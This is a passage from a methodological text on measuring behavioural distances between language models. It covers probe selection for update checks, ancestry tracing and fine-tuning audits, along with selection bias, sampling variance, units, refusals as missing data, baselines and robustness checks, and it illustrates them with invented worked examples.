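A family tree also doesn't determine how much two models differ. Some common clustering methods use only the order of the distances, so squaring every distance would produce the same groups. A pair twice as far apart as another would become four times as far apart, and comparing the groups with the known ancestry could not show which ratio was right. Biologists face a similar limit. Sober (2024), in *Taxa and Genealogy*, defends the cladists' approach but notes wide agreement that whether a set of species belongs in one genus or several is a matter of convention.

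Success on one task can still be a reason to try a distance on another. Yax and colleagues found that their distances also helped to predict benchmark scores, which is direct evidence for that use. Anyone using the same distances to check updates to a chatbot would need to test whether they detect the changes its users care about.

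## Choosing probes for a stated purpose

No probe set suits every purpose, so the choice should start from the decision that the distance will inform. A company about to release an update, a developer who suspects a competitor of copying its model and an auditor looking for one kind of training material all need different probes, but they can follow the same procedure:

1. Write down the decision and the result that would change it. The company might delay its update if more than 5 per cent of answers would change.
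2. Define the probe population and the settings. For the company, this could be last month's customer requests, sent with the hidden instructions its service normally adds.
3. Draw a random sample from that population and decide how much each domain counts.
4. Fix the probes and weights before computing any distance, and divide the probes at random into a working part and a held-out part.
5. Use the working part to correct the scoring rules, for example if they count two differently worded refusals as different answers. Then compute the reported distance once, on the held-out part.

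Fixing the probes first stops people from dropping the ones that give an unwelcome result, which is easy to do without meaning to.

### Probes for what users will notice

A company that wants to estimate how many answers an update will change for its users should sample from what they ask. Researchers outside the company rarely have its records, but they can use public collections of conversations. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints of a small Qwen model on 128 prompts. They took 52 from WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT), 64 from ELI5 (questions that need long answers) and 12 from No Robots. These prompts are closer to everyday use than exam questions are. However, the researchers chose how many to take from each source, so an average over all 128 does not describe any particular service.

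A random sample may contain too few rare requests that matter. Suppose that 2 per cent of a service's requests are borderline (all figures in this example are invented). A random sample of 500 would include about 10, too few to measure anything. The company could instead draw 250 borderline requests and 250 others, then weight the two averages by 0.02 and 0.98. If the disagreement rate is 0.30 on borderline requests and 0.05 on the rest, the overall rate is

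$$0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.055$$

Without the weights it would be 0.175, more than three times too high. The extra borderline requests reduce the standard error for that domain from about 0.14 to 0.03, but they raise the standard error of the overall rate from about 0.010 to 0.013, because fewer probes come from the requests that make up most of the traffic.

### Probes for tracing ancestry

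Tracing ancestry calls for the opposite choice: probes on which fine-tuned models still behave like their parent, while unrelated models do not.

*TokenPrint* has 250 probes, some easy and some hard. Nearly every competent model completes the easy ones, such as "The capital of France is", the same way, so they mainly check that a model is working normally. The harder ones cover little-known facts, recent events and knowledge in Chinese. For each probe, the method compares the 20 tokens that each model ranks highest, read from a layer near its output. Removing the common-knowledge domains hardly affected how well the method recognised related models, but removing all the domains of little-known facts together made it noticeably less accurate. On the Chinese probes, two Qwen models were 6.2 times as similar to each other as a Qwen model was to a Llama model, while the gap was smaller on code.

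The researchers tested the probes on five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, its reasoning model. The true base was the most similar candidate for one of the five and the second most similar for the other four. For two of those four, the chat version of the same base came first. The probes therefore narrow the search to close relatives but do not reliably identify the parent. Shared training data also raises the overlap. Three pairs of Pythia models trained on the same data, but with no weights in common, had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for three fine-tuned models and their bases. A developer could not conclude from an overlap of 0.45 that a competitor had copied its weights.

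The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* uses far more probes, none of them chosen for closeness. Ten commercial models wrote 100,000 incomplete sentences, and every model under comparison predicts what comes next. The method then builds a list of likely ancestors:

1. Compute the average distance from the model under investigation to each candidate.
2. Test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, by shuffling the distances among the candidates separately for each sentence.
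3. If it is, add that candidate to the list and repeat the test with the rest. Stop when no remaining candidate is unusually close.

The researchers tried this on 455 models from Hugging Face. When two true ancestors were hidden among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 entries. This was a fairly easy test, because the other candidates were randomly chosen unrelated models. A real investigation would include siblings and other models from the same developer, which can also be unusually close.

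The number of sentences needed depended on the models' ancestry, because the resemblance weakens with each further round of fine-tuning. Performance levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000 sentences. As with other sampling errors, halving the smallest gap the method can detect takes four times as many sentences.

### Probes for detecting one kind of fine-tuning

An auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain material needs probes where that training changes the model's responses. Helm and colleagues mapped their fifty versions of LLaMA-2 with a method for this called the data kernel perspective space. The method has four steps.

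1. Each model answers each of $m$ probes $r$ times.
2. The researchers compute an embedding of every answer and average the $r$ embeddings for each probe.
3. The distance between models A and B combines the differences between their averaged embeddings $\bar{x}$:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert \bar{x}_{A,j} - \bar{x}_{B,j} \rVert^2}$$

4. A technique called multidimensional scaling places the models as points in a space of few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the computed ones as closely as possible. Three models at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another, for instance, form a right-angled triangle on a flat map. With many models the match is usually only approximate.

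An ordinary classifier can then learn, from the points for models whose training is known, which region of the map contains the models trained on the material. It labels a new model by that model's position on the map.

With this formula, if two models differ by the same amount on every probe, using four times as many probes halves the distance. Distances from probe sets of different sizes are therefore not on the same scale, though this doesn't affect the shape of a map. The method also keeps only the average answer to each probe, so a model that always writes lukewarm reviews could appear close to one that writes glowing and scathing reviews equally often.

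In the comparison described earlier, matching the probes to the task cut the number needed from fifty to ten. The ten political probes also gave some indication of how much political material each version was trained on. A version's position along the line that best separated the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the amount of that material. With ten unrelated probes, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

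The researchers also placed 58 models on the map using prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, then predicted each model's toxicity from that of its nearest neighbour. With enough prompts, this worked better than averaging the toxicity of the models each one was known to descend from or to have contributed to. A model's position on a map made from suitable probes can therefore predict a particular kind of behaviour better than its ancestry can.

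### How error falls as probes are added

Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, put the idea of a well-chosen probe into mathematical form. They assume that the squared difference between two models on a probe $q$ is a sum of a few parts:

$$d^2(q;A,B) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_\ell(q)\,\phi_\ell(A,B)$$

Each part corresponds to one way the models can differ. The number $\phi_\ell(A,B)$ is how much A and B differ in that way, and $\alpha_\ell(q)$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the probe reveals it. In an invented example, two models differ by 5 in their political training and by 2 in how long-winded they are. A political question with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1 gives a squared difference of 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2. A sports question with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 gives 0.45.

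Suppose a share $\rho$ of the probe population has a coefficient of exactly zero for some difference. The chance that $m$ random probes all miss it is $\rho^m$. If classifying the models requires detecting $k$ such differences, the chance of missing at least one is at most $k\rho^m$. Helm and colleagues prove that the probability of doing no better than guessing is at most $k\rho^m$ plus a term that shrinks as the number of models with known labels grows.

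The first term falls quickly when useful probes are common. The figures below are for a single difference.

| Share of useless probes | 5 probes | 10 probes | 20 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Doing better than guessing is a low standard for a classifier, and extra probes cannot make up for having too few labelled models. In one simulation, a model's label depended on ten yes-or-no features together, which have 1,024 possible combinations. With 100 labelled models, the classifier's accuracy stayed close to chance however many probes it had.

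The researchers then tested three kinds of change to real systems. The first test used 100 versions of a small Qwen model, fine-tuned on political questions. The second used 100 chatbot configurations, half of which had one hidden sentence telling them to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. The third used 120 systems that looked up documents about a fictional company, and some of these systems could also see restricted financial or personnel files.

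For each task, the experiments compared "signal" probes aimed at the change, "orthogonal" probes on other topics, and a "uniform" mix of the two. The signal probes gave the lowest error and the orthogonal probes the highest. But even the orthogonal probes did better than guessing in all three tasks, which means that few of them can have had a coefficient of exactly zero and that the sharp division between useful and useless probes is a simplification.

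An auditor may not know in advance which probes are useful, so the researchers also tried to find them from a pilot run. They recorded the squared difference on every probe for every pair of models, looked for the main pattern in that table, and kept the probes that contributed most to it. The chosen probes matched the intended signal probes only loosely, with agreement between 0.15 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The selection still helped. For the systems with restricted files, ten of the chosen probes brought the error close to zero, while about twenty of the rejected ones left it above 10 per cent. Probes chosen with full knowledge of the task did even better.

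This calculation doesn't use the labels, so it finds the probes on which the models differ most, whatever the reason. If half the models had also learned to write much longer answers, the pilot run might select the probes that best show differences in length, and the auditor would then be testing for length instead of the intended difference.

### Selection error

Selecting probes because they separate two models makes the models look further apart than they are, and this can happen even when the models are identical. Suppose, in an invented example, that two copies of the same model give different answers to 100 of 1,000 requests because of random sampling. If someone keeps only those 100 requests as the most informative, the disagreement rate on the recorded answers is 100 per cent. If every request was equally likely to produce a disagreement, new answers to the same 100 requests would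 differ on only about 10.

Singling out the topic with the largest measured difference can mislead. Suppose two checkpoints disagree on 20 per cent of requests in each of 20 topics, and someone tests 50 requests per topic. By chance, the topic with the largest measured difference will show a disagreement rate of about 31 per cent. Reporting it as the topic that changed most would be wrong, because it changed no more than the others, and the measured rate overstates how much it changed.

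Collecting new answers to the same probes corrects only the error from random sampling. Of the earlier checkpoints, B changed mostly on code and C mostly on borderline requests. On an even mix of the two domains, their distances from the base model are 0.225 and 0.20. If someone keeps only the probes on which B differs from the base model, 89 per cent of them will be code. On those probes, B's distance is 1, and C's is about 0.12 if the two checkpoints' changes are independent within each domain. Both figures could be repeated exactly with new answers, but they greatly exaggerate the difference between two checkpoints that have moved about equally far on the even mix.

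The remedy is to compute the reported distance on new probes drawn without regard to how the models answered them. The result is a fair estimate for whatever the new probes were drawn from, whether a topic that someone singled out or the whole population. An auditor who only wants to classify models can still use selected probes, because nobody will read the distance as a measure of how much users will notice. The auditor then has to estimate the error rate on models that played no part in choosing the probes.

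### Saving money without biasing the result

Keeping separate data for the final measurement adds to the cost, especially when a commercial model scores every answer. Zhang and colleagues show how to reduce the cost without affecting the result. They trained a small Qwen model three times with reinforcement learning and compared the original with the checkpoints after 10, 50 and 250 steps. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10. They used 64 prompts to select the best checkpoint and 64 others to measure its quality. The reason for using separate data is the same when selecting probes. Whatever scores best on the data used to select it probably owes part of its lead there to luck.

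The method needs fewer scores because some cancel out. If the original model and a checkpoint write exactly the same answer, its score has no effect on the difference between them, so the answer doesn't need to be scored. The method identifies these cases before any scoring by checking only whether the texts match, so it cannot favour one checkpoint. In all 504 comparisons, it gave the same result as scoring everything. Selecting probes by how far they separate the models also looks efficient, but it uses the outcome that the researcher wants to measure.

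The researchers increased the number of matching answers by linking the random draws. They drew an answer from the original model and reused it for the checkpoint with a probability that depended on how likely each model was to produce it. Otherwise, they drew another answer from the checkpoint in a way that left its overall probabilities unchanged. With linked draws, skipping unnecessary scores cut the total computation needed to compare the original with the 10-step checkpoint by 21 to 27 per cent. The saving was less than 3 per cent for the 250-step checkpoint, which seldom produced the same answer as the original.

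These savings apply to differences in scores, not to behavioural distances. Linking the draws also changes the disagreement rate. For the earlier pair of models with opposite preferences between two tokens, it would cut the rate from 52 to 20 per cent, which is the total variation. With linked draws, two identical models would never disagree, so there would be no self-disagreement to subtract, but the resulting rate is not comparable with one from independent draws.

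### More probes or more answers per probe

Someone who can afford 1,000 answers from each model could use 1,000 probes once each or 100 probes ten times each. If the distance is a plain average over probes, its variance is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{r}\right)$$

$\sigma_p^2$ is how much the true difference varies from probe to probe, and $\sigma_a^2$ is how much the measured difference varies when the models answer the same probe again. Collecting more answers per probe reduces only the error from $\sigma_a^2$, while using more probes reduces the error from both. The standard errors below use invented values of 0.04 for $\sigma_p^2$ and 0.16 for $\sigma_a^2$.

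| Probes | Answers per probe | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.064 |

Zhang and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of the 64 test prompts from every model, yet at the 10-step checkpoint the range of plausible values for the improvement in score included zero in all three training runs. That range reflected uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which more answers to the same 64 prompts would not have reduced.

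Repeated answers are more worthwhile when new probes are expensive, for instance because an expert has to write them. If a new probe costs $c$ times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per probe is about $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_a^2/\sigma_p^2}$. With the values above and $c = 25$, this formula gives 10 answers per probe.

They are also necessary for distances that square the difference between average answers, as the data kernel perspective space does. Random variation in the answers makes two averages differ even if the models are identical. If the true squared difference on a probe is $\delta^2$, and the answers of the two models have variances $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$, the expected squared difference is

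$$\delta^2 + \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{r}$$

If the true squared difference is 4 and each model's answers have a variance of 3 (again, invented numbers), the estimate averages 10 with one answer per probe and 4.6 with ten. Adding probes while keeping one answer for each would only bring the estimate closer to 10. Helm and colleagues used one answer per probe throughout, which may do little harm when sorting models into groups, since all the distances are inflated. It is riskier when ranking checkpoints by distance, because a checkpoint whose answers vary more will appear to have moved further.

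One answer per probe is usually nearly enough at temperature 0, but at higher temperatures some probes need more answers than others. In *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models*, Browder, Duh and colleagues (2026) had a translation model translate 1,000 English sentences into Zulu ten times each. The embeddings of the translations varied more for short sentences than for long ones, so extra translations would have helped most for the short sentences.

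## When two distances can be compared

Saying that checkpoint B has moved further from the base model than checkpoint C means comparing two measurements. The comparison has a clear meaning only if nothing differs between the measurements except the checkpoint. Five things have to stay the same:

- the probes and their weights
- the settings, including the temperature, any hidden instructions (the system prompt) and the chat template, which is the markup that separates a user's words from the model's
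- the judge, embedding or other tool that turns answers into table entries
- the unit
- the zero point, or what a distance of zero stands for

A comparison that meets all five conditions is commensurate. If a condition fails, the two numbers still look normal, so it helps to know how each failure affects the results.

### Probes, settings and scoring

Adding probes that every model answers the same way shrinks every distance. Gower (1969), in *A survey of numerical methods useful in taxonomy*, explained the same effect by comparing seven fruits on eight characters, such as whether they were round or had a stone. Apples matched pears on seven characters and oranges on four. One proposal at the time was to define groups by fixed levels of similarity, so that two organisms with a similarity below 0.5, for example, would belong to different genera. Gower rejected this because anyone could raise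 all the similarities by adding characters that every fruit shares, such as being unable to sneeze.

Eight such characters would raise the apple's similarity to the pear from 0.88 to 0.94 and its similarity to the orange from 0.50 to 0.75. The distances would halve, from 1/8 and 4/8 to 1/16 and 4/16, but the orange would still be four times as far from the apple as the pear is. Padding a probe set is therefore harmless if both checkpoints are tested on the same padded set, but if only B is, B will look too close to the base model. A rule such as "delay the update if more than 5 per cent of answers change" also makes sense only for a particular probe set.

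A change of settings can look like an effect of fine-tuning. In an invented example, the base model and C run with different chat templates and disagree on 15 per cent of probes. Running the base model with both templates shows how much the template alone changes its answers. If they differ on 12 per cent of the probes, the 15 per cent is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed anything. Subtracting 12 from 15 would not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the template may affect C differently. It is better to run C again with the right template.

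The choice of judge can also create or hide a distance. Suppose the base model answers all of 100 borderline requests, while C answers 80 and gives general information but no instructions for the other 20. A judge that counts those 20 responses as answers gives a distance of 0, and one that counts them as refusals gives 0.20. Each embedding also has its own scale. Multiplying every number in an embedding by ten would multiply every straight-line distance by ten without changing the models.

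The entries in a column also have to mean the same thing for every model, an assumption that Klabunde and colleagues state for comparisons of classifiers. A multiple-choice test breaks this assumption if it shuffles the four options separately for each model and the table records only the letter chosen. Two models that always pick the same answer will then appear to disagree on about 75 per cent of questions.

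### Units

Changing the unit of one measurement can change how much that measurement contributes to the squared distance. Gower gives an example of two imaginary specimens that differ by 2 mm in length, 0.2 mm in breadth, 1 mm in height and 3 g in weight. The squared distance between them is 4 + 0.04 + 1 + 9 = 14.04. If length is measured in centimetres instead, the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 + 1 + 9 = 10.08, and the share due to length falls from 28 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent.

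For language models, the most common problem arises when distances are measured per token, because different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can split the same passage into different numbers of tokens. In an invented example, two pairs of models each have a total KL divergence of 50 nats on a 1,000-byte passage. The first pair's tokenizer produces 200 tokens and the second pair's produces 250, so the divergences are 0.25 and 0.20 nats per token. The first pair looks 25 per cent further apart, although the totals are equal. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.05 nats (0.072 bits) per byte for both pairs.

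Two models with different tokenizers have no shared list of next tokens over which to compute a divergence. For example, one may assign a probability to "unhappy" as a single token while the other assigns one to "un". Kishino and colleagues avoid this problem by using the probability of each whole passage. Fine-tuned versions of one base model usually share its tokenizer, so per-token figures can safely be used to compare them on the same texts.

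Measuring divergence in bits per byte does not make results from different texts comparable. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so a byte carries different amounts of meaning in the two languages. Texts also differ in how predictable they are. A divergence of 0.1 bits per byte is about 14 per cent of the 0.71 bits of information per byte that Kishino and colleagues estimate for their passages, but it would be half of the information in a text with 0.2 bits per byte.

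Squaring the differences before averaging them can also change the order of two distances, although taking the square root of both distances never does. Suppose B differs from the base model by 1 on each of two probes, and C differs by 0 on one and 1.8 on the other. B is further from the base model by the average difference (1 against 0.9), but C is further by the average square (1.62 against 1).

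### KL on two different tasks

Two KL values in the same unit may still not be comparable if they come from different tasks. In an invented example, fine-tuning changes a model by 0.05 nats per token on factual questions with 10-token answers, and by 0.005 nats per token on mathematics problems with 1,000-token solutions. The KL of a whole response is then 0.5 nats for the factual questions and 5 nats for the mathematics problems. The change on mathematics is therefore ten times as large as the change on factual questions when measured per response, but only a tenth as large when measured per token.

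Equal lengths would not fully solve this, because tasks also differ in how many tokens involve a real choice. The same KL per token can occur with very different numbers of changed tokens, as it did with the compressed models.

Ranking the two values therefore requires a further argument that links KL to something with the same meaning on both tasks. One could count how many final answers changed on each task, which replaces KL with another distance. Or one could measure the KL from a reference change, such as 8-bit compression, on both tasks. If compression gives a KL of 0.1 on the factual questions and 2 on mathematics, fine-tuning moved the model five times as far as compression did on the factual questions and two and a half times as far on mathematics. The two ratios can be compared, but they are relative to compression, which may itself damage performance more on one task than on the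 other.

Ranking two checkpoints needs such an argument only if B's KL is larger on one task and C's on the other.

### Ranges

A disagreement rate of 8 per cent can be large or small, depending on the two models' error rates. On questions with one correct answer, the disagreement rate must lie between the difference and the sum of those error rates. The table shows three invented pairs of models, all with 8 per cent disagreement.

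| Error rates | Lowest possible disagreement | Highest possible disagreement | Position of 8% in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% and 4.5% | 0% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 2% and 10% | 8% | 12% | 0 |
| 30% and 30% | 0% | 60% | 0.13 |

The first pair share almost no errors. In the second pair, the less accurate model makes all of the other model's errors plus some more, and the two disagree only on those additional errors. The third pair agree far more than their error rates require.

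Which column to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company counting changed answers needs the raw 8 per cent, because each change affects a customer equally whatever the ceiling is. A researcher asking whether two models fail on the same questions needs the position in the range.

The limits can also decide a ranking of checkpoints in advance. If the base model and B each miss 5 per cent of the questions and C misses 20 per cent, B's distance from the base model must be between 0 and 10 per cent, and C's between 15 and 25 per cent. C must be further away, so the ranking adds nothing to the accuracy scores. Similarly, a shrinking disagreement rate between successive checkpoints may only mean that the model is becoming more accurate.

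### Refusals and other missing entries

When a model refuses a probe, researchers may leave that entry blank and compare each pair of models only on the probes that both answered. This can produce distances that contradict one another. In the invented table below, each of three models refuses one yes-or-no question.

| | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | refuses | yes | yes |
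| Model B | yes | refuses | yes |
| Model C | yes | no | refuses |

Probe 3 is the only one that both A and B answered, and they gave the same answer, so the distance between them is 0. B and C have only probe 1 in common and also gave the same answer, so their distance is 0 too. A and C have only probe 2 in common and gave different answers, so their distance is 1.

These distances cannot come from a metric. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only for identical things and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Here the distance from A to C is 1, but the other two distances are both 0. No map could show this, because A and C would both have to be in the same place as B and also be apart. *Numerical Classification and Cluster Analysis*, a review of methods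 for ecologists, warns that measures that are metric on complete data may not be when entries are missing.

A single missing entry can make distances contradict each other. In *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, Gower (1971) gives an example with three organisms and four characters, where one of the twelve entries is missing. The second and third organisms match on every character available for both, so the distance between them is 0, but the first organism is 2/3 away from the second and 1/2 away from the third. Filling the gap with either possible value removes the contradiction.

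Gower's coefficient, which the paper introduces, averages over the possible comparisons:

$$S(A,B) = \frac{\sum_k c_k\,s_k}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity on character $k$, from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is 1 if the comparison is possible and 0 if it is not. Gower distinguishes two reasons why a value may be blank. The information may be missing, as when a fossil is too damaged to show whether the animal had a certain feature. Or the animal may be known to lack the feature, so there is no colour or size to record.

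For the second case, he suggests treating the feature as a primary character and its properties as secondary ones. If both organisms have the feature, the primary character's score is how similar the feature's properties are in the two organisms. If only one has it, the score is 0. This is easy to apply to models, where the primary character is whether the model answers the request and the secondary one is the content of the answer.

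The right score is less clear when both models refuse. Gower's scheme can either give a shared absence the full score of 1 or leave it out of the average. He found the first option perverse, because two organisms that both lack a feature would score higher than two with slightly different versions of it. But he thought that no single rule suited every case, and said he had never needed a coefficient with primary and secondary characters himself. Unlike a missing wing, a refusal is something users see and have to deal with. For a company checking an update, two refusals of the same request are a real agreement, so the full score makes sense.

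The simplest solution is to count refusal as one more possible answer. In the table of three models, A and B then differ on two of the three probes, B and C differ on two, and A and C differ on all three, so the distances are 2/3, 2/3 and 1. These satisfy the triangle inequality, as disagreement rates always do when no entries are missing and the weights are fixed. If A and C differ on a probe, B cannot match both, so every probe that adds to the distance between A and C also adds to at least one of the other two distances.

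Leaving refusals out can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the base model answers all 100 requests, B refuses 40 of them but otherwise gives identical answers, and C answers all of them but gives different answers to five. On the requests that a model and the base model both answered, B's distance from the base model is 0 and C's is 0.05. If refusals count as answers, B's distance is 0.40 and C's is still 0.05. The first method compares C with the base model on all 100 requests but B on only 60, leaving out every request on which B changed.

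A drawback of counting refusals is that it treats a change from "yes" to "refuses" as at least as large as a change from "yes" to "no". Someone who disagrees can give the changes different sizes, as long as they fix those sizes before the comparison.

A blank caused by a lost connection, by contrast, contains no information about the model, and the remedy is to run the probe again. If that is impossible, researchers can keep only the probes for which every model has an entry. This preserves the triangle inequality, but adding one model with many gaps then removes probes from the comparisons between all the other models. When there are very few gaps, how researchers handle them hardly matters. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, compared stories by five language models and skipped missing entries, but only 0.05 per cent were missing.

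### Scales that depend on the other models

Features measured in different units, such as the length of an answer and the rate of refusals, need a common scale before anyone can average them. For numerical characters, Gower divides each difference by the character's range:

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{|x_{A,k} - x_{B,k}|}{R_k}$$

He allows $R_k$ to be the range in either the whole population or the sample. If it is the sample range, the distance between two models depends on which other models are in the study. Suppose three models write answers averaging 10, 12 and 20 words. The range is 10, so the first two are 0.2 apart. Adding a fourth model that averages 110 words raises the range to 100, and the first two are then 0.02 apart.

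This shrinks all the distances together if there is only one feature, so their order stays the same, but with several features it changes each feature's weight and can therefore change the order. The table below uses invented numbers and adds refusal rates for the same four models.

| | Average length (words) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 5 |
| Checkpoint B | 12 | 15 |
| Checkpoint C | 20 | 0 |
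| Model D | 110 | 10 |

Without D, B's scaled differences from the base model are 0.2 for length and 0.67 for refusals, which average 0.43. C's are 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67, so C is further away. Including D, a long-winded model, leaves the refusal differences unchanged but cuts the length differences to 0.02 for B and 0.1 for C. B's distance is then 0.34 and C's is 0.22, so B is further away.

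Dividing by the standard deviation of the sample has the same weakness. Fixing the scale in advance avoids it, for example by using 0 to 100 per cent for refusals and 0 to 500 words for length. The 500-word limit is arbitrary, but it doesn't change when models are added. If a later model exceeds it, Gower's similarity can become negative, so the rule should also cover values outside the range.

### Where zero is

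Raw distances can put two models in the wrong order if part of each distance comes from something other than a difference between the models. For sampled answers, the obvious correction is to subtract the models' average disagreement with themselves. Suppose that B's raw disagreement with the base model is 0.30 and C's is 0.20, but the average self-disagreement is 0.20 for B and the base model and 0.05 for C and the base model. The corrected distances are 0.10 for B and 0.15 for C, so C is further away. Comparing B's raw distance with C's corrected one would be worse than comparing two raw or two corrected distances, because zero would mean identical answers for B but identical probabilities for C.

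For each probe, *TokenPrint* divides the number of tokens on both models' top-20 lists by the number on either list. Some of this overlap has nothing to do with the probe, because models may rank common words highly for almost any probe. To estimate that part, *TokenPrint* compares one model's list for one probe with the other model's list for a different probe. It averages the overlap across 200 such mismatched pairs and subtracts this baseline from the raw score. The baseline averaged 0.089 for models with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for models with different ones.

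| Pairs of models | Raw similarity | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia models trained on the same data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The gap between the first two rows shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02, so most of it came from tokens that the Pythia models favour whatever the probe. But unrelated models still score 0.17 after the subtraction, so zero on the corrected scale is the level of overlap on mismatched probes, not the level for unrelated models. The correction makes the sizes easier to interpret, but it did not help to tell related pairs from unrelated ones. A randomly chosen pair from the same family scored higher than a randomly chosen pair from different families 86 per cent of the time before the subtraction and 85 per cent after it.

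Mismatched probes also cannot correct for tokenizers that split the same word differently, so the measured similarity between models with different tokenizers may still be too low. Cerebras-GPT models were trained on the same text collection as Pythia but with a different tokenizer, and their corrected similarity to Pythia was 0.35. Two other models trained on that collection with Pythia's tokenizer scored 0.43. The tokenizer may explain the gap, although the developer and the training recipe also differed. These scores come from the models' final outputs, where the Pythia models score 0.43 with one another. The 0.35 in the table comes from a layer just before the output, so it is not comparable with these scores.

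Sedaghat Payam uses a baseline of similar prompts instead of random ones. The study took 51,240 stories that five models had written from the same 10,248 prompts, and compared them on 213 features of perspective, plot, characters and so on. Stories from the same prompt may be alike simply because the prompt asks for a certain kind of story. For each prompt, the study therefore also compared one model's story with another model's stories from the three most similar prompts. The result is an index:

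$$\text{index} = \frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}$$

$D_{\text{same}}$ is the average distance between two models' stories from the same prompt, and $D_{\text{matched}}$ is the average distance when the prompts are similar but not identical. The index averaged 0.41, meaning that stories from the same prompt were about 41 per cent closer together than stories from similar prompts.

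This baseline removes similarity that comes from the general subject, along with any habits the models show across similar prompts, but it keeps the effect of details found only in the exact prompt. Sedaghat Payam tried to reduce that effect by excluding the features most closely related to each prompt, and the index barely changed. But the main version of this check excluded only about two of the 213 features per prompt, and in borderline cases the automatic method agreed with the author's judgement only 62 per cent of the time.

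The index also depends heavily on how similar the other prompts have to be. The next table uses only the most similar prompt, with similarity measured by embeddings (maximum 1).

| Minimum similarity between prompts | Prompts left | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 6,048 | 0.39 |
| 0.70 | 2,223 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 690 | 0.25 |

Closer prompts should produce more similar stories, which lowers the baseline and therefore the index. The strictest rule also keeps a different set of prompts, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from each cause. Either way, one study could report an index of 0.40 and another 0.25 for the same five models.

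Both baselines can hide similarity between two models. If two models wrote nearly the same story whatever the prompt, their stories from the same prompt would be no closer than their stories from similar prompts, and the index would be near zero. If two models listed the same 20 tokens after every probe, *TokenPrint* would subtract 1 from 1 and get 0. These corrected scores measure how much more alike two models are when they receive the same input than when they receive different inputs, not how alike they are overall.

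Subtracting a baseline and dividing by it can also give different rankings. Suppose that sharing a prompt cuts the distance from 0.50 to 0.30 on one group of features and from 0.10 to 0.05 on another. The first group has the larger absolute reduction (0.20 against 0.05), but the second has the larger proportional reduction (50 per cent against 40). Sedaghat Payam chose proportions because raw distances on different groups of features may not be comparable, but still cautions against treating the differences between groups as a definitive ranking. Reporting the raw distance and the baseline with the corrected figure lets readers do either calculation.

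## Testing whether a conclusion survives other probes

Suppose a developer concludes that checkpoint B has moved further from the base model than checkpoint C. To find out how much this conclusion depends on the probes, the developer can repeat the comparison with resampled probes, with one domain left out at a time, with reworded probes, and with a separately built set. With more models, the developer can also correlate the distance tables from different probe sets.

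The invented figures below cover three more domains for the two checkpoints that swapped ranks earlier when the weight on code changed. Each entry is the rate at which a checkpoint disagrees with the base model on 1,000 probes.

| | Code | Maths | Borderline requests | Advice | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.174 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.146 |
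| B minus C | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.028 |

### Resampling the probes

Resampling measures how much the result depends on which probes happened to be drawn.

1. From the 1,000 probes in each domain, draw 1,000 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some probes will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute both distances on the drawn probes, using the same draw for B and C.
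3. Repeat this a few thousand times and look at how much the difference between B and C varies.

The standard deviation of those differences estimates the standard error. It is largest if B and C never change their answers on the same probe, and in that case it is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{b_j+c_j-(b_j-c_j)^2}{1000}} = 0.0076$$

where $b_j$ and $c_j$ are the two distances in domain $j$. The observed difference of 0.028 is almost four times as large, so C would come out ahead in about one resample in 10,000 at most.

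### Leaving out one domain at a time

| Domain left out | Distance of B | Distance of C | Further from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.118 | 0.158 | C |
| Maths | 0.163 | 0.153 | B |
| Borderline requests | 0.205 | 0.108 | B |
| Advice | 0.188 | 0.145 | B |
| Translation | 0.198 | 0.168 | B |

Leaving out code reverses the order, although resampling left almost no doubt about the original ranking. That ranking isn't necessarily wrong, but B's lead depends on code. If code has weight $w$ and the other four domains share the rest equally, B's lead is $0.30w - 0.04(1-w)$, which is zero when $w$ is about 0.12. B has therefore moved further if code gets more than about 12 per cent of the weight.

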